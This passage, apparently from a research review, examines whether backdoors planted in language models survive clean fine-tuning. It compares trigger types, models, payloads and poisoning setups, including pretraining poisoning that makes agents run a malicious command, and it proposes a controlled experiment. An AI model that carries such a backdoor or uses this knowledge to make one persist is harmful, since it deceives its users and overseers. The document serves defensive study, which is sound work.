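A backdoor triggered by a topic could plausibly survive clean fine-tuning better or worse than one with another kind of trigger, and finding out which requires measurement. Training on a topic uses many differently worded prompts, which might produce a backdoor that tolerates small weight changes. But a backdoor that has to distinguish biblical prose from other old-fashioned prose might depend on a boundary that such changes easily disrupt.

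The basin account helps explain why the amount of new data can matter more than the number of passes. In the BERT study, most backdoors weakened at first and then levelled off during 25 passes over the same data. When the researchers increased the number of clean reviews from 1,000 to 512,000, the largest dataset neutralised the attack. They suggest the model had little left to learn from repeated examples, while new ones kept changing its weights. More reviews would also contain more natural counterexamples, so this experiment does not separate the two explanations.

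The distance that fine-tuning moves a model's weights can't by itself predict whether a backdoor survives, because the weights can move a long way in directions that hardly affect it. Clean instruction tuning considerably changed the predictions of Kim and colleagues' models, yet mean ASR remained above 65%. Those backdoors may have had wider basins, or the training may have moved the weights along the basins without leaving them.

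Model size may also affect the basin's width. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights before their ordinary abilities collapse. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* used models with only 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, so the narrow basins it found might be partly due to the models' small size. But in the word and phrase results, survival does not increase steadily with model size, and a basin that is wide for random changes can still be narrow in the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

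### Predictions for each type of trigger

Of these explanations, natural counterexamples best explain the differences between abstract triggers, because a backdoor triggered by a common style could disappear while one triggered by a rare style survives. A proper test would keep the backdoor fixed and vary only how often its trigger occurs in the clean data.

| Explanation | Prediction for lexical triggers | Prediction for abstract triggers | Evidence |
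|---|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | Rare tokens survive, especially with untied embeddings | Little protection, because their words are common | The derivation is exact for the embedding row, but "cf" survived in one untied model and vanished from another |
| Little overlap with clean text in later layers | Strange strings survive | Familiar topics and styles are more exposed | Indirect: clean text did not remove Bouger and colleagues' three-word triggers, but nobody compared overlap across trigger types |
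| Natural counterexamples | Rare strings survive, common words fade if they activate the payload | Common topics and styles fade, rare ones survive | Fits the contrast between GPT-4o's style and emotional style; in BERT, relevance to the task mattered more than frequency |
| Redundancy | Single words are fragile, longer strings survive if parts can replace one another | Survive if any of several cues is enough | Models do recognise partial triggers, but the longer-trigger results are mixed and later layers can be a shared weak point |
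| Reuse of existing features | A new detector may be necessary, though the payload can reuse old features | Unclear: shared features persist, but the link to the payload may not | Lasnier and colleagues found shared heads for a lexical trigger only |
| Narrow basin | Fragile if the weights move far enough in a sensitive direction | Unknown | Small models with three fixed-string triggers; no comparison of width across trigger types |

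## Is the trigger the cause, or do payload, model and training explain the difference?

These explanations matter only if the trigger type itself affects how well a backdoor survives. Nearly every comparison so far also varied other factors, such as the model, payload or clean data, and any of these can change ASR as much as the trigger does.

### Nine backdoors averaged two ways

*Backdoor Collapse* combined each of three triggers with each of three models, so we can average its ASRs after clean fine-tuning by trigger or by model:

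| Trigger | Average ASR | Model | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 55.4% | Mistral-7B | 41.5% |
| "Current year 2024" | 69.2% | Llama-3-8B | 90.3% |
| *Romeo and Juliet* passage | 96.8% | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6% |

The choice of trigger changed the average by up to 41 points and the choice of model by up to 49. When measured by retention, the gaps are 39 points for trigger and 54 for model.

Both gaps depend on which three triggers and which three models the researchers picked, so this does not show that the model generally matters more than the trigger. Without Mistral, the two remaining models differ by less than 1 point, while the triggers differ by 13 points.

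The averages also don't show that the model's effect depended on the trigger. The choice of model made a large difference to ASR for the word and the phrase but little for the passage, whose ASR ended between 92% and 100% on every model. Adding the separate effects of trigger and model would give the passage an ASR of 113% on Llama-3, so part of this pattern arises because ASR can't exceed 100%.

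In a standard analysis of variance, the model accounts for 45% of the variation among the nine figures, the trigger for 26%, and particular combinations of the two for 29%. With only one run per combination, that last share could be a real effect or chance. If it is all chance, gaps this large would appear between models about 15% of the time even if the model had no effect, and between triggers more than 25% of the time even if the trigger had no effect. These probabilities are rough because the calculation assumes normally distributed errors, and ASR cannot exceed 100%.

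One backdoor strongly influences the result. The "cf" backdoor in Mistral started at 90.2% and ended below 4% under each of four repairs: clean fine-tuning, distillation, Fine-Mixing and training a defensive backdoor into the model. The researchers trained the "cf" backdoor only once, so applying more repairs to the same model cannot show whether Mistral is bad at retaining rare-token backdoors or that training run produced a weak one.

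The model with the lowest ASR, averaged over the three triggers, depended on the removal method: it was Mistral after clean fine-tuning, Llama-3 after distillation and Qwen2.5 after Fine-Mixing. With the defensive backdoor, ASR differed by 44 points between triggers but by only 22 between models.

### The same phrase with another payload

*Backdoor Collapse* also tested the year phrase with a different payload on two of the models. When the phrase accompanies a harmful request, the model first writes a refusal and then gives the harmful answer anyway. The table compares this payload with the original one, an answer that begins with "Aha":

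| Repair | Qwen2.5, "Aha" | Qwen2.5, harmful answer | Mistral, "Aha" | Mistral, harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 84.7% | 7.7% | 22.8% | 34.6% |
| Distillation | 78.0% | 0% | 93.2% | 61.5% |
| Fine-Mixing | 1.3% | 0% | 49.2% | 21.7% |

On Qwen2.5, the two backdoors started at the same ASR but ended 77 points apart after clean fine-tuning. The three triggers with the "Aha" payload ended only 13 points apart on that model. The phrase survived better on Qwen2.5 with the first payload, but better on Mistral with the second.

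The new test used only 26 samples, so 7.7% is 2 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 24%. That is still far below 84.7%. Mistral had 9 successes, with a 95% interval of 19% to 54%. This range includes the 22.8% for the first payload, so Mistral's apparent increase may be noise.

Along with the payload, the prompts changed from film reviews to harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench, and the trigger phrase gained a full stop. Unlike "Aha", the second payload also conflicts with the model's original safety training. Clean fine-tuning might restore the model's tendency to stop after a refusal, especially if the clean examples include refusals. The result shows that a retention figure for the year phrase doesn't carry over when the task and payload change, but it can't separate their effects.

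Bouger and colleagues' design isolates the payload better, because their eight triggers share one form and only the payloads differ in kind. But their clean control run removed none of the backdoors, so it could not show whether some payloads are easier to remove than others. A longer run on the same model might show this.

### Trigger and model size in one experiment

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested each of two triggers at three model sizes. One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The payload was always the same malicious command. The researchers trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, including 0.1% poisoned text. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into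 an agent that runs terminal commands.

The table gives ASR at the end of clean training, averaged over three seeds (random starting conditions):

| Model size | File path | Rare punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models trained without poison never produced the command, so the baseline is zero. The gap between the triggers grew from 11 points on the smallest model to 82 on the largest. Both triggers are lexical because they depend on particular characters, so triggers of the same type can differ greatly. The direction of the gap is also hard to reconcile with the missing-gradient explanation, which predicts that the rarer string should last longer.

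However, these figures reflect both how well the models learned the backdoors and how well the backdoors survived. There is no useful starting ASR because, before supervised fine-tuning, the models had not learned the agent's conversation format and rarely produced the command. On the largest model, ASR after supervised fine-tuning was 92.0% for the path trigger and 13.1% for the punctuation trigger. The later stages changed these figures little, to 92.7% and 10.5%. The punctuation backdoor may have faded during the first clean stage, or it may always have been weak.

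The two triggers also appeared in different contexts. The path was part of the user's request, while the punctuation was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task. Moving the punctuation to a random position in the task gave a similar ASR of 12.5%, but the punctuation was still irrelevant to the task.

Hu and colleagues count a success if any of 32 attempts at a prompt contains the command. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

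1 − (1 − p)^32.

An ASR of 92.7% then requires a p of only about 0.08. The average per attempt can be higher, because the attack may succeed far more often on some prompts than on others. This 92.7% is therefore not comparable with 92.7% in a study that makes one attempt per prompt.

The way the attackers wrote the poisoned documents mattered more than the choice of trigger. With the path trigger on the largest model, one document format ended at 92.7% and another at 3.2%. Chance also had a considerable effect. One of the three runs behind the 10.5% figure for punctuation ended at 20.0%, so the other two averaged less than 6%.

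### Starting strength and the poisoned data

Similar triggers can produce backdoors of different strengths before clean fine-tuning begins. When Raghuram and colleagues poisoned 5% of the positive reviews with a single word, the attack success rate was 93.9% for "Seriously" but 71.4% for "Honestly". If clean fine-tuning then removed more of the "Honestly" backdoor, that could be because the model had learned it less well.

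The number of poisoned examples affects this starting strength. In single runs with the punctuation trigger, Hu and colleagues found a final ASR of 20.0% when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, 0.8% when the share was ten times smaller, and 1.4% when it was 200 times smaller. They attribute the slight rise at the lowest rate to noise. The same poisoning rate can also produce different numbers of poisoned examples for different triggers, because some triggers, such as a grammatical transformation, may not be possible in every sentence.

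The labels on the poisoned examples can affect how widely a backdoor works. With false labels, Raghuram and colleagues needed only 20 poisoned reviews to reach an ASR of 100% on four collections of reviews, including two that they had not used for training. Their "tell me seriously" backdoor, planted with correct labels, worked less well outside the collection they had poisoned. The trigger phrases and training collections also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. They applied clean fine-tuning only to the models poisoned with correctly labeled examples, so their results don't show whether false labels make a backdoor harder to remove.

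The method of planting the backdoor is another confound. The ordinary rare-token backdoors that Cui and colleagues planted through training almost vanished from their two larger models. BadEdit, which writes a backdoor directly into the weights, persisted better as model size grew, although its ASR was only about 48% to 54%. So a comparison between a trained word backdoor and an edited one would be weak evidence about the effect of their triggers.

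The number of backdoors in a model may also affect whether they are removed. Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors at once in some of their agents, then added another backdoor with a known trigger through further training. This erased the original backdoors in about 36% of cases, compared with 56% when the agent had only one. The further training included a trigger, so these figures do not measure clean fine-tuning, but they are a reason not to compare a model with one backdoor to a model with eight.

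### The clean training and the test

Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning can also change the result. LoRA adds an update sΔW to the original weights W, where s is a scaling factor. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, analyse this for a linear classifier, which is far simpler than a language model. They derive a condition under which the correct label beats the payload on triggered input:

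s > [ρ_bd ÷ (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × [σ_pre ÷ σ_Δ].

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest factors by which W and ΔW can stretch an input vector. ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, ρ_cl is how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean input, and ρ_tr is how much the trigger can change the update's effect. The condition requires ρ_cl to be larger than ρ_tr.

If σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, ρ_bd is 0.3 and ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.2, then s must exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.2 × 20 = 30. The guarantee holds only if ρ_bd is the backdoor's exact strength, since a stronger backdoor would need a larger s. Luong and Chen found that σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre in BERT and the related model RoBERTa, and they believe this is why ordinary LoRA rarely removes backdoors.

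The trigger type could matter here by changing ρ_tr, which could be larger when a trigger rewrites most of the input in another style than when it inserts one word. LoRA would then have more trouble removing backdoors with stylistic and syntactic triggers. The earlier LoRA results on film and product reviews do not fit this prediction, because the syntactic trigger ended near the measurement floor while the word trigger survived.

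Learning rate can change the outcome even when the data and the number of steps stay the same. With the Adam training algorithm, one step usually moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, so a hundred steps can move it by about 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.00005 and about 0.001 at 0.00001. When Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a larger learning rate made the results vary more across three seeds, but reaching a high ASR still took roughly the same number of poisoned batches. That experiment tested how models learn backdoors, so a comparison of trigger types should also vary the learning rate during clean fine-tuning.

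Clean datasets also differ in how often they contain the trigger feature. The BERT experiment with common trigger words measured this frequency, but the studies of GPT-4o's style and emotional prose did not.

The test data can matter just as much. Raghuram and colleagues fine-tuned their "tell me seriously" model on 100,000 clean Yelp reviews. Its attack success rate (ASR) was then 52.9% on the poisoned SST2 collection but 5.0% on Yelp. Corrected for floors of 9.9% and 3.0%, retention is 0.48 on SST2 and 0.02 on Yelp.

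### An experiment that isolates trigger type

To find the effect of trigger type, researchers could cross it with the other main factors:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Trigger type | Rare token, ordinary phrase, long passage, grammatical template, style, topic |
| Triggers of each type | Two |
| Payload | A fixed harmless sentence, or a refusal |
| Model | Three families, at similar sizes |
| Training of the backdoor | Three seeds |
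| Clean fine-tuning | Full and LoRA, each at two learning rates |

This requires 216 backdoored models (6 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3) and 864 runs of clean fine-tuning, which is large but realistic. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models to study how well defenders can find triggers. They used six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, single-token and semantic triggers, and more than one payload. Clean fine-tuning a collection like theirs would already help show whether the trigger is the cause.

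A study needs at least two triggers of each type because triggers of the same type can behave very differently, as the file path and the rare punctuation did. If it tested only "cf" and biblical prose, researchers could not tell whether a difference came from the types or from those two triggers.

The backdoors should also start equally strong, with the same loss on triggered inputs, L_trig, and a payload that is equally rare without the trigger. Some triggers will need more poisoned examples than others to reach that loss, so the models generally can't match in both starting strength and number of examples. A smaller second set of models could use equal numbers of examples. The same model should write all the poisoned answers, because the source of the answers affected backdoor survival in the agent experiments.

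Researchers can add the trigger "cf" to a question about cooking without changing what it asks, but they cannot do the same with a topic trigger, such as a politician. The best available control for a topic trigger is a set of questions about a similar topic, matched for form, length and difficulty.

Researchers should fine-tune all the backdoored models on the same clean data and count how often each trigger's feature occurs in it. For style and topic triggers, they could compare two versions of the data, one with no natural examples of the feature and one in which 1% of the examples have it. Testing the models after, say, 50, 200 and 1,000 steps would show whether one backdoor lasts longer or only fades more slowly at first.

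An unpoisoned copy of each model should go through the same clean fine-tuning and take the same triggered tests before and after it. Researchers can then correct each ASR with the floor measured at that point, instead of assuming the floor stays constant.

Researchers should also test fake triggers on the backdoored models. Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens on models with backdoors that switched off refusals, and many tokens that nobody had planted also worked. On Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. Testing an unpoisoned model would not reveal this general weakness, so researchers need fake triggers of the same kind as each real one, such as another rare token or another old-fashioned style.

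More test prompts cannot replace repeated training runs. With 500 prompts, the standard error of an ASR from sampling prompts is at most 2.2 points. But if ASR varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 16 runs per trigger type for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points at the 5% significance level. The proposed experiment has 36 backdoored models per trigger type for each clean fine-tuning method, though these also differ in underlying model and payload.

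For any two trigger types, the researchers could then compare backdoor retention within each of the 24 combinations of model, payload and clean fine-tuning method. If backdoors with one trigger type survive better in nearly all of them, trigger type has an effect of its own. If they survive better only on one model or with one payload, the advantage depends on that model or payload.
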